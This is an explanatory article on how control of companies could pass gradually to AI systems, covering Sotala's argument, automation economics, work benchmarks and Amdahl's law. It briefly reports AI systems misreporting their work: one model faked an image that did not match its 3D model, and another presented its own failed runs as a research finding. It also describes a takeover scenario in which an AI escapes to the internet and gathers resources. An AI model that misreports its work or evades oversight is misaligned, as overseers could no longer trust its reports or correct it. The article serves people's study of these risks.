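# AI-run companies and the gradual transfer of control from people to AI systems

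## The argument that control of companies could pass to AI step by step

An AI-run company is one in which AI systems make the main business decisions, whether or not people own it or work there. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI argue that such companies could spread until people had lost control of much of the economy, and then of much of society. Owners and managers would hand over one task after another, each time for an ordinary business reason such as lower cost, so control could pass to AI without a machine revolt or any other single event, and without anyone deciding to hand over everything.

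The AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala makes the argument in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The argument takes up two paragraphs in a passage on power gradually shifting to AIs. The chapter is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work a person can do, but the process described in those two paragraphs starts with much simpler systems.

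AI agents now come closest to the systems Sotala imagined. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. As of December 2026, agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The six steps

Sotala did not number the steps. In order, they run as follows.

1. People automate whatever they can, because machines cost less and do many things better. Sotala took this to be a trend that runs through all of history and shows no sign of stopping, and cited estimates from 2013 and 2017 that the machine learning and robotics of the day could already take over about half of all paid tasks.
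2. Almost any business might run better under a custom-built mind, Sotala's term for an AI designed to run that particular business in place of its managers and possibly of all its staff. Such a mind could think faster and better, handle more information at once, and work for a single purpose.
3. Running a business takes agency, which here means the capacity to act on one's own. A company that wants the benefits of step 2 therefore gives the AI as much freedom to act as the job requires.
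4. Rivals must follow. A company that keeps human managers while its competitors switch to AI is likely to lose to them.
5. Systems that began simple and of limited intelligence gain power and responsibilities as they learn and as their owners upgrade them.
6. Large parts of society end up under AI control.

The first three steps explain why one company might put an AI in charge. Step 4 extends the argument to companies that would prefer not to, and step 5 explains why more transfers of power would follow the first. None of the steps requires an AI to want power or to be very intelligent at the start.

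Step 4 comes later in the chapter than the other two paragraphs, in Sotala's discussion of why people might deliberately let an AI act freely. Without enough regulation, companies and states could compete to reduce human control, much as governments now compete to lower taxes. The sequence includes this step because the argument would otherwise apply only to the most enthusiastic firms.

Step 2 contrasts a single purpose with office politics, the effort that staff spend on their own standing and share of resources at the organisation's expense. Sotala wrote that office politics weakens every large organisation. Economists would class it as a case of the agency problem, the loss that arises when someone who acts for another has different aims and the other cannot fully observe what they do. Step 3 uses "agency" in a different sense, to mean only the freedom to act.

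### How the argument grew between 2015 and 2018

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, already contained most of this argument, although companies had only a small part in it. The survey described two separate arguments that AGI could be dangerous. One concerned a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of AGIs. The other concerned a gradual change. AI had already automated many jobs, and AGIs should be able to do most jobs better than people. As humanity came to rely on AGIs, it would leave more and more decisions to them, and they would become ever harder to replace, even if they stopped being obedient.

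The survey also describes how step 1 would keep going, with each stage of automation creating demand for more capable AI. The narrow AI of the time needed major changes, or a complete redesign, for each new task. As companies automated the tasks that suited it, the remaining work, which demanded flexibility, would make up a growing share of the economy. The reward for building a more general AI would grow with that share.

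Sotala and Yampolskiy used the company mainly as an illustration. They wrote that an AGI could hold power in a corporation by acting as its executive or by carrying out the many low-level tasks that the corporation depends on each day. They also named corporate management, fraud detection and warfare as fields that could benefit from as much intelligence as possible. If opponents in such a field were adopting autonomous systems, they argued, the resulting arms race would leave little choice but to give these systems more control.

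The argument began to centre on companies in April 2016. In the first post of the blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala presented the gradual shift of power alongside three sudden routes and wrote the sentence about simple systems gaining responsibilities, which is now step 5. That version ended with a warning that the AI "might not remain docile forever". Sotala's second post that month added the business case for putting an AI in charge of a company, perhaps in place of every employee: its speed, its grasp of information and its freedom from office politics. The post also gave the bluntest wording of step 4, that if your competitors have AIs running their companies and you don't, "you're likely to be outcompeted".

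The 2018 chapter combined the two posts. It replaced the "sufficiently sophisticated AI" of 2016 with a mind custom-built for one business and dropped the remark about docility from the passage.

### Several routes to the same end

"Disjunctive" is a term from logic for a statement of the form "A or B or C". Sotala was answering a common criticism that arguments for AI risk depend on a long series of events, all of which have to occur. On this view, an AI would have to escape and then grow powerful enough to take over the world before anyone noticed. Sotala replied that there are several routes to disaster and any one of them could be enough, so blocking one would leave the others open.

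*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a disaster that needs several conditions together can be no more probable than the least probable of them. A disaster that needs only one of several conditions is at least as probable as the most probable of them. If four independent events each have a probability of 10 per cent, the chance that all four happen is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The second figure depends on the events being independent, and would fall to 10 per cent if the four always happened together or not at all. Sotala's routes are not independent, since progress on one can open another.

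The 2018 chapter describes the gradual shift as one of four broad ways AI could become powerful enough to be dangerous. In two of the others, a single system could quickly overtake humanity, or a community of AIs that traded with one another could do so together. In the last, an AI could be good enough at one critical thing, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people, to do enormous harm without being superior in general. Sotala's diagram of these routes connects them with "or".

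The argument is disjunctive only in that it offers several alternative routes to power. The steps within the gradual route mostly depend on one another. If a custom-built mind did not run a business better, for example, rivals would have no reason to adopt one. Step 2 is less strict, since speed alone might be enough without the other two advantages. All the routes concern power, but in Sotala's scheme a catastrophe also requires the AI to act on values at odds with human ones, a question the chapter mostly leaves to other work.

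### How it differs from a sudden takeover

Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a blog summary of the chapter, describes two ways AI could take control. In the "classic takeover", one AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. It rapidly improves itself, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers resources and strikes. In the "gradual takeover", many corporations, governments and individuals voluntarily turn functions over to many AIs. The systems are narrow at first, but continued upgrades give some of them general intelligence, and eventually the AIs make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then much depends on the systems, which are profitable and good at supplying what people want.

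In the sudden scenario an AI escapes, and that event could, at least in principle, set off an alarm. In the gradual scenario control passes to AI through a long series of purchases. Each step is legal and looks sensible to whoever takes it, so it is hard to say which one should have set off the alarm. Sotala noted in 2016 that the two can also combine, because an AI that had slowly gained a great deal of power might then find a way to gain much more at once.

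*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction between "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in one overwhelming event, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up past a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gave the slow process the name now in use. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power.

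The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classifies loss of control by how the AI behaves, which does not quite match the division between slow and sudden loss. In "active" loss of control, AI systems work against human oversight. In "passive" loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Sotala's six steps describe the passive kind, though the systems in place after the last step might later start to work against oversight.

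Researchers have given active loss of control far more attention than the passive kind, which limits how far their results apply to AI-run companies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-copying. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a judgment about the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The review excluded passive loss of control, but a company could hand its decisions to an AI with none of the studied properties because the AI was good at the work.

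### Losing jobs, losing decisions, and losing the power to take decisions back

People who discuss AI in business often treat three different losses as one. An invented firm, Marlow Fittings, helps to show the differences. It sells taps and pipes to builders and employs forty people.

Suppose that Marlow automates its warehouse and its invoicing, and thirty people lose their jobs. The owner and the remaining managers still control the firm. They choose the suppliers, set the prices and decide which customers may pay late, and they can hire people again if the automation works poorly.

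Suppose instead that all forty people stay, but an AI agent now sets the prices, orders the stock and decides who gets credit, while the staff carry out its choices. Marlow has become an AI-run company without dismissing anyone. The owner has delegated these decisions, which means giving another party the power to make them, within stated limits and subject to recall. Recall would work here because the old purchasing manager still works at the company and knows the suppliers. If the owner ends the arrangement on Friday, people can be making the decisions again on Monday.

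In a third version, all forty stay, and the owner and managers make every important decision. But years ago they gave the credit checks to an AI system. The firm's insurer now covers unpaid bills only if the system approved the customer. Nobody on the staff can read the system's records, and the clerk who used to do the checks has moved to sales and forgotten how. Marlow has lost only the power to take back one small decision. This kind of loss requires handing something over first, but it can be something small.

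The owner of Marlow has formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, in all three versions. Real authority is effective power over the outcome, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. In the second version, most of the real authority has passed to the agent. Sotala gave a purer case, in which an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

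A person in such arrangements may be "in the loop", where they must approve each action, or "on the loop", where they watch and can step in. Both terms come from military planning. Neither role guarantees real authority. Sotala cited a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on automatic missile and rocket defences, whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

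*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues for a definition that fits these cases well: people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to set new goals later. Control also exists at different levels, so an owner can lose control of daily prices but still control who sets them. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In the third version, Marlow's credit system doesn't control the firm or have plans for it, but the owner has still lost control.

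Sotala's argument is about the second and third losses; the 2018 chapter expressly sets technological unemployment aside. The wording of step 6 could refer to either loss. "Under AI control" could describe a society in which AI systems run most companies but people can still dismiss them. Three years earlier, Sotala and Yampolskiy had made the more definite and much stronger claim that people would find AGIs ever harder to replace.

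## How work gets automated, and whether that reaches management

Sotala's argument starts from the observation that people have historically automated whatever they could. Economists have a more exact account of how this happens, which helps explain why running a company may be harder to automate than weaving or bookkeeping.

### When a firm gives a task to a machine

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. At Marlow Fittings, the invented seller of taps and pipes, a credit clerk reads applications, looks up payment records, decides which builders can buy on credit and phones the ones who complain. A machine seldom takes over all of a job's tasks at once. It might look up the records first and start making the decisions some years later, while the clerk still makes the phone calls.

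Joseph Zeira built this idea into a model of economic growth in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it further in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and later papers. Their model ranks the tasks in an economy from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Machines do the tasks on one side of a cut-off, and people do the rest. The cut-off depends on prices as well as ability, so where wages are low, people may keep tasks that a machine could do better.

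For a single task, the rule is that a firm switches to a machine once the machine's cost per unit, including errors, falls below the worker's. That cost is the price of doing the work plus the chance of an error times the cost of an error. Suppose Marlow's clerk costs $4 a case and gets 1 per cent of cases wrong, and each wrong decision costs the firm $50. The clerk's full cost is $4 + 0.01 × $50, or $4.50 a case. A machine that costs $1 a case before errors and gets 5 per cent wrong has a full cost of $1 + 0.05 × $50, or $3.50, so Marlow should use it. If the machine gets 8 per cent wrong, its full cost is $5.00, and Marlow should keep the clerk. The break-even error rate is 7 per cent, so Marlow would save money with a machine that made six times as many mistakes as the clerk.

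Marlow could also pay a person $2 a case to check the machine's decisions. If the checker catches every error, the machine and checker together cost $3.00 a case, which is less than either the clerk or the unchecked machine with a 5 per cent error rate. But if the machine's error rate falls to 3 per cent, it costs only $2.50 a case unchecked, and Marlow saves money by dropping the checker, even though the machine still makes three times as many mistakes as the clerk did. A person can therefore go from doing the task to approving the machine's work to having no role, without anyone having to believe that the machine has better judgment.

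The same rule gives a different answer when errors are very expensive. Suppose Marlow has to decide whether batches of gas valves are safe to sell, and a mistake costs $2 million. The table uses the earlier running costs and error rates, and adds a machine slightly more accurate than the clerk.

| Who decides | Running cost per case | Error rate | Full cost at $50 an error | Full cost at $2 million an error |
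|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $4 | 1% | $4.50 | $20,004 |
| Machine | $1 | 5% | $3.50 | $100,001 |
| Machine | $1 | 8% | $5.00 | $160,001 |
| Machine | $1 | 0.9% | $1.45 | $18,001 |

Running costs now hardly matter. The $3 a case that the machine saves would cover only 1.5 extra errors in a million cases, and the machine that was clearly the better choice at $50 an error now costs about $80,000 a case more than the clerk. But the machine in the last row saves about $2,000 a case, so it would be worth using even if it cost hundreds of times as much to run as the clerk. High stakes therefore delay automation, but they also make it very hard to refuse once a machine has a better record than the people doing the work.

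The record needed for this comparison is often hard to get. By the usual statistical standards, a firm would need roughly 150,000 decisions from people and as many from the machine to tell an error rate of 0.9 per cent from one of 1 per cent. A bank that makes small loans can collect that many, but a board that buys three companies in ten years cannot measure its own error rate, let alone a machine's. The rule also counts only the errors that the firm pays for, and which errors those are depends partly on liability law.

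### New tasks and bottlenecks

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that two centuries of automation haven't left people with very little to do because economies also create new tasks in which people start with the advantage. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about six in ten American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. But new tasks are not guaranteed to keep pace with the lost ones. In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly made up for lost ones in the United States in the four decades after 1947, but fell behind in the three decades after 1987.

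AI seems to be creating some new tasks too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

New tasks do more to protect people's jobs than to keep people in control. For example, Marlow's former clerks might find work photographing taps for an AI agent that runs the online shop.

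Displacement also slows down at bottlenecks. Most products need many tasks, so when some of them speed up, the rest still limit total output. If an order takes ten hours of work and a machine cuts eight of those hours to zero, the order still takes two hours. Output per hour of work can therefore rise at most fivefold.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because people tend to adopt tools when they are busy anyway. Developers with the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produced about seventeen times as many lines of code. They saved 180 per cent more bundles of changes and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but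 made only 30 per cent more releases of finished software.

Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review the code, accept it and decide when to release it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

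A simplified calculation shows how tightly an elasticity of 0.25 limits output. For one stage of production in which AI output *A* and human effort *H* count equally, the standard formula with this elasticity is output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If *H* stays at 1 and *A* rises to 2.8, the measured rise in coding activity, output rises to 1.24. Output never passes 1.26, however much *A* increases.

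Even the software that came out may not have found many users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the bottlenecks may differ. AI tools are also furthest along in coding, so the figures may not apply to other fields.

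The bottleneck matters to the argument about AI-run companies because deciding whether work is good enough to release is a small piece of management. The person who does this has a secure job as long as AI can't be trusted with the decision, but also keeps the company from getting most of the gains it has already paid for, which increases the reward for replacing them. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that the reward for more general AI grows as the easy tasks disappear, and the same reasoning applies to the approval step.

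### Forecasts about managers, 1958 to 2017

The idea that management will be automated next is nearly as old as the business computer. In *Management in the 1980's* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would do to middle managers what time-and-motion engineers had done to factory workers. Planning would move to specialists and top executives, many middle-management jobs would become more routine and lose pay and status, and large companies would centralise again. They thought top executives had little to fear and would do more of the creative work themselves.

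Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, went further in *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* (1960). He expected that well before 1985 machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. But he thought people would still have work, including in management, because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, more gets done when people do the work where the machines' lead is smallest, because the machines are then free to work where their lead is larger. He did expect computers to make more of the daily decisions.

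By 1985 no machine could do what Simon had foreseen. Computers had taken over many routine decisions, such as when to reorder stock, and left the unusual ones to people. Leavitt and Whisler were partly right about the shape of companies, though the change came somewhat later than they predicted. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied more than 300 large American firms for *The Flattening Firm* (2006) and found that the number of levels between division heads and the chief executive fell from the mid-1980s on. Yet Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini calculated that the number of managers and administrators in the American workforce roughly doubled in the 35 years after 1983, while employment in other occupations grew by less than half.

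The two estimates Sotala cited came much later, and neither was about management in particular. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had machine learning researchers judge whether computers could take over 70 occupations, and used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. That figure was based on whole occupations, although Sotala described it as a share of tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks inside each job in a working paper the OECD published in 2016, and estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk.

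In *A Future That Works* (2017), James Manyika and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology, suitably adapted, could automate tasks that take up about half of the time people spend on paid work worldwide, but could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of occupations. In their middle scenario, half of all paid work would not actually be automated until about 2055.

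Mass displacement had not happened a decade after Frey and Osborne wrote. American employers employed about 20 million more people in 2023 than in 2013. That doesn't refute either study, since both were mainly about what was technically possible, but it shows that actual displacement can fall far short of that.

Both studies also rated management among the work least susceptible to automation. Frey and Osborne's model gave chief executives a 1.5 per cent chance of automation, and McKinsey ranked managing people as the hardest kind of work to automate. Sotala cited these studies to support the general trend, but at the time they were evidence against extending it to managers.

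That ranking is now dated. Frey and Osborne counted creative and social intelligence among the barriers to automation, but language models turned out to be good at writing, analysis and persuasion. McKinsey had estimated that it was technically possible to automate 16 per cent of the work of managing and developing people, and in 2023 it raised that estimate to 49 per cent.

### How much paid work AI can do now

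Since 2025, researchers have been able to test AI systems directly on work that people get paid for. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert in about 48 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

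GDPval gives each model a well-specified task and most of the material it needs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is tougher because it uses whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis, with a median length of 11.5 hours and an average price of $633. Trained evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they decide the client would.

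When the index launched in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

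How models compare depends heavily on the choice of test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, took the jump on the Remote Labor Index as proof that the model could do things that no earlier one could. But he noted that Opus 5.5 still led on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval.

Whether AI is cheaper than a freelancer depends on the cost of each attempt as well as the pass rate. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each acceptable result would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. With the same budget and a 41.3 per cent pass rate, the cost would be about $360, which is below the average price, but freelancers charged $200 or less for half of the projects. Checking which results are acceptable adds to the cost.

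AI is not yet reliable at checking work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still weak at using that kind of software. A company that let AI systems approve one another's work would risk accepting bad work in the same way.

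Scores on other tests vary widely. APEX-Agents contains tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, and the leading model in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5 per cent. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best score is 19.3 per cent, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety filters lower this score somewhat by blocking some of the work in biology and cybersecurity.

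Kan and colleagues object to tests like GDPval that choose occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. They add that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a top model, which is another instance of the cost rule. A test designed to be hard for the best models will give different results from one designed to resemble the economy, and neither measures the share of jobs that AI can do.

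A small test by the research group Epoch AI may be the most telling one of AI judgment in ordinary office work. The group gave its own staff's tasks to leading models and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that every result would have needed revising or redoing if a human colleague had handed it in. The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

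Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model could by then usually do it in one try and staff had begun to delegate it to AI. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up that included newer models, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

These tests all measure ability, whereas Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use its Claude models for. In the September 2025 edition, businesses handed over a task more or less whole in 77 per cent of their use through Anthropic's programming interface, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. So businesses that build AI into their own software delegate more than individual users do, at least on the tasks they choose to build for.

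None of the benchmarks tests work that is very similar to management. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients and projects whose results take a long time to judge, and much of a manager's work has those features. Trials in which AI systems run a whole business are closer to management.

### Whether the trend extends to managers

A trend that could simply stop is weak evidence, but a mechanism behind this one makes it considerably stronger. The cost rule applies to a manager's tasks as much as to a clerk's, and it increasingly favours automation. Benchmarks show error rates falling, and prices can fall at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that was faster and cheaper to use than its predecessor.

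Predictions about what machines will never do have a poor record, which is also a reason to doubt that management can't be automated. Economists once expected computers to be confined to routine work that people could spell out in rules, but computers now do other kinds of work too. A manager's job, like any other, is a bundle of tasks, and some of them are routine, such as approving expenses, drawing up rotas, forecasting sales and writing reports. AI will very likely take over many of these.

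The history of automation contains almost no examples of machines taking over a company's main decisions. Looms, tills and spreadsheets did tasks under human direction, in companies where people chose what to make and whether to keep the machine. One could also describe this history as a trend towards people doing less of the work and more of the deciding, and the growth in the number of managers fits that description fairly well.

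The failed forecasts are weak evidence either way. Simon's failed because the machines of 1985 could not do the work, so it is little guide to what would happen if machines could.

Comparative advantage implies that people will keep some tasks, but not that those tasks will carry authority. If AI's lead over people is largest in weighing information and smallest in fixing boilers, the efficient arrangement is for AI to manage and people to fix boilers. The principle also doesn't imply that people could live well on the wages.

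People could keep some management roles however good the machines become, because customers may prefer to negotiate with a person and many people think a human should decide whether to sack someone. These preferences may weaken as people get used to dealing with machines, and a struggling firm may not be able to afford to follow them.

Management differs most from other work in that its big decisions are rare and unlike one another, and their results arrive late and mixed up with luck. A board might buy only three companies in ten years. Marlow can tell within months whether a machine judges credit better than its clerk, but it may never find out whether a machine would be better than its owner at deciding to open a second warehouse. An owner who can't calculate the costs will rely on something else, such as the AI's good record on smaller decisions, consultants' advice, or what rival firms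 are doing. That could keep people in charge long after a machine would have done better, or just as easily put a machine in charge before there is good evidence for doing so.

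## Speed and information: what an AI manager could do that a person cannot

A company might put an AI system in charge even if the system's judgment were no better than a person's, because the system could decide sooner or consider more information. Sotala claims both advantages in the second step. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the size of each, which depends heavily on the kind of business.

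### Fast thinking, no rest and many copies

An AI manager could save time by thinking faster than a person, working without rest, or running as many copies at once. Sotala discussed all three in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), several years before applying them to companies.

Sotala noted that even a 10 per cent lead in thinking speed gives the faster mind more than an extra month each year, and the lead matters most when a decision is urgent. Companies can already pay for extra speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token (a piece of text often shorter than a word).

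Working without rest may be worth more than thinking faster. A manager who works 50 hours a week is away for 70 per cent of the week. If a supplier asks a question at six on Friday evening and the manager answers at nine on Monday morning, the supplier has waited 63 hours. An AI that thought no faster than the manager would still have answered more than two days earlier.

Copying an AI saves the time it takes to find and train people. Sotala wrote that a person needs two or three decades to grow up and be educated before doing skilled work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run it. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. Subagents are AI agents that work on parts of a larger job.

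As Sotala pointed out, hiring more people lets an organisation do more thinking in parallel but doesn't speed up any single line of thought. An AI that thinks faster than people would therefore give a company something it can't get by hiring, while running many copies of an AI would be a cheaper way to get more parallel thinking.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If five managers each get 10 per cent of decisions wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in about 0.9 per cent of cases. If five copies of one system make the same errors, the vote is still wrong in 10 per cent of cases. The rate for real copies is somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

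### Why a hundredfold speedup can shrink to two and a half

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out why adding processors to a computer often helps less than people expect. The same reasoning gives a general formula for bottlenecks. If *p* is the share of the total time taken by the steps that speed up, and they become *s* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose Marlow Fittings takes 100 days to bring out a new tap. Thinking and communicating take 60 of those days: designing the tap, comparing quotes, writing to suppliers, and agreeing on a price. In the other 40 days, a supplier makes the tools, builders try out samples, and a laboratory certifies the tap for drinking water. If AI does the thinking and communicating 100 times faster, that part takes 0.6 days instead of 60, and the whole cycle takes 40.6 days. Marlow is then about 2.5 times as fast, and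 an even faster AI could save at most another 0.6 days.

| Share of the cycle that speeds up | Speedup if that share becomes 100 times faster | Speedup if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

A factor of 2.5 is still a large advantage. Marlow could go through the cycle nine times a year, while a rival without AI would manage fewer than four. But once the AI is fast, making it faster saves almost no time. Paying for a mode 2.5 times as fast would cut the 0.6 days to 0.24, saving less than nine hours in a 40-day cycle.

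Removing people from the process can save far more time. Suppose the owner spent ten of the original 60 days reading and approving proposals. The cycle now takes 50.5 days if the owner keeps this role, and 40.6 days if the owner lets the AI approve its own proposals. Once the AI is fast, the owner's approval is the largest delay the company could choose to remove. This gives the company a specific motive to take Sotala's third step, granting the AI freedom to act.

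Amdahl's formula assumes that the steps follow one another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, uses it to show that if a stage takes a fifth of the total time, making that stage 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. The paper also warns that in real projects the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. If Marlow designs the packaging while the laboratory runs a longer test on the tap, designing the packaging faster saves no time. The share *p* can also grow, as when AI starts to speed up testing as well as design.

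A company can also use the extra capacity to do more things at once, without finishing any of them sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about Amdahl's law in 1988, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents. In that paper's model, agents let a company take on more routine problems in the same time, but a person still has to think about the new parts of a job, and extra agents don't help with that. Marlow could design twenty taps at once and send them all for certification together, but the owner would then have twenty designs to approve.

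### Businesses with little to wait for

The share *p* is close to 1 when a company's product is information and its customers respond within seconds. *The Automatic Corporation*, a blog essay about fully automated companies, gives two examples. The first is high-frequency trading firms, which trade within fractions of a second and which the essay describes as already pure software. The second is companies whose product is a web app. Buying online advertising and setting prices in a web shop are similar.

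Trading also shows that people can lose the chance to step in when nothing slows a process down. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for most people to work out what was happening. Regulators then required automatic pauses in trading when a share's price moves too far. In Amdahl's terms, they deliberately lowered *p* to give people time to intervene.

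Demirer and colleagues concluded that human review still holds back software releases, even though software development seems like it should have a high *p*. That may change. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's view that the finding reflects workflows designed before AI, and that companies could also use AI to cut red tape around approvals.

Construction, farming and drug development are at the other extreme. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength no matter how quickly the site manager makes decisions, and a drug trial has to last long enough for side effects to appear. But even a builder makes some decisions where most of the delay is thinking, such as whether to accept a supplier's offer that expires in an hour. Speed is therefore a reason for almost any company to hand particular decisions to an AI, but it is a reason to hand over the whole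 company in only a few industries.

### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

By Amdahl's formula, speeding up one stage never slows down the whole process. In practice it can, if people have to check the results. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that handles tasks arriving at random. It either does each task by hand or has AI write a draft, which a person then reviews. Some errors get past the reviewer and come back later as extra work. Standard queueing theory gives the average time a task waits before someone starts on it:

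average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average human time per task

Here ρ is the share of the team's time that the work takes up, and *c*² measures how much the human time varies from task to task. AI usually lowers the average time, but it can raise the variation sharply, because most drafts need only a quick look while a few need long repairs.

Suppose a team gets eight tasks every ten hours and needs exactly one hour for each. By the formula, the average task waits 2 hours. With AI drafts, a review takes 18 minutes, but 5 per cent of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes 8 hours to fix. Average human time per task falls by 30 per cent, to 42 minutes, which would look like a success in a report on time per task, but the average wait rises to 3.2 hours.

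The result reverses when the team is nearly overloaded. If 9.5 tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is 9.5 hours without AI and 5 hours with it, because any saving in average time per task shortens the wait a lot when the team has almost no slack.

Bartolucci and Vivo also derived how a sensible reviewer would behave as the queue of AI work grows. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the risky ones. This is a mathematical result, and they did not measure how often it happens in real offices. But it describes how a manager could still formally review the work while the AI system makes more and more of the decisions.

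### Why companies have layers of managers

The second advantage, information, matters because people can attend to so little at a time. Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" to describe how people try to decide sensibly with limited knowledge, attention and ability to work out consequences. They therefore settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. Simon saw organisations partly as a way around these limits, since they divide a problem too big for one person into pieces that individuals can handle.

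The economist Roy Radner analysed how organisations can divide up the work of processing information in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). Suppose a company has 1,024 sales reports to add up, and each takes a person one minute. One person would need 17 hours. If 512 people each add up two reports, then combine their totals in pairs until one total is left, the job takes 11 minutes. Twice as many reports would take only one minute more, given twice as many people. Layers of staff save a lot of time, but the company has to pay many salaries. Adding up sales loses nothing the final reader needs, but most reports are not sums, and each layer that summarises them has to leave something out.

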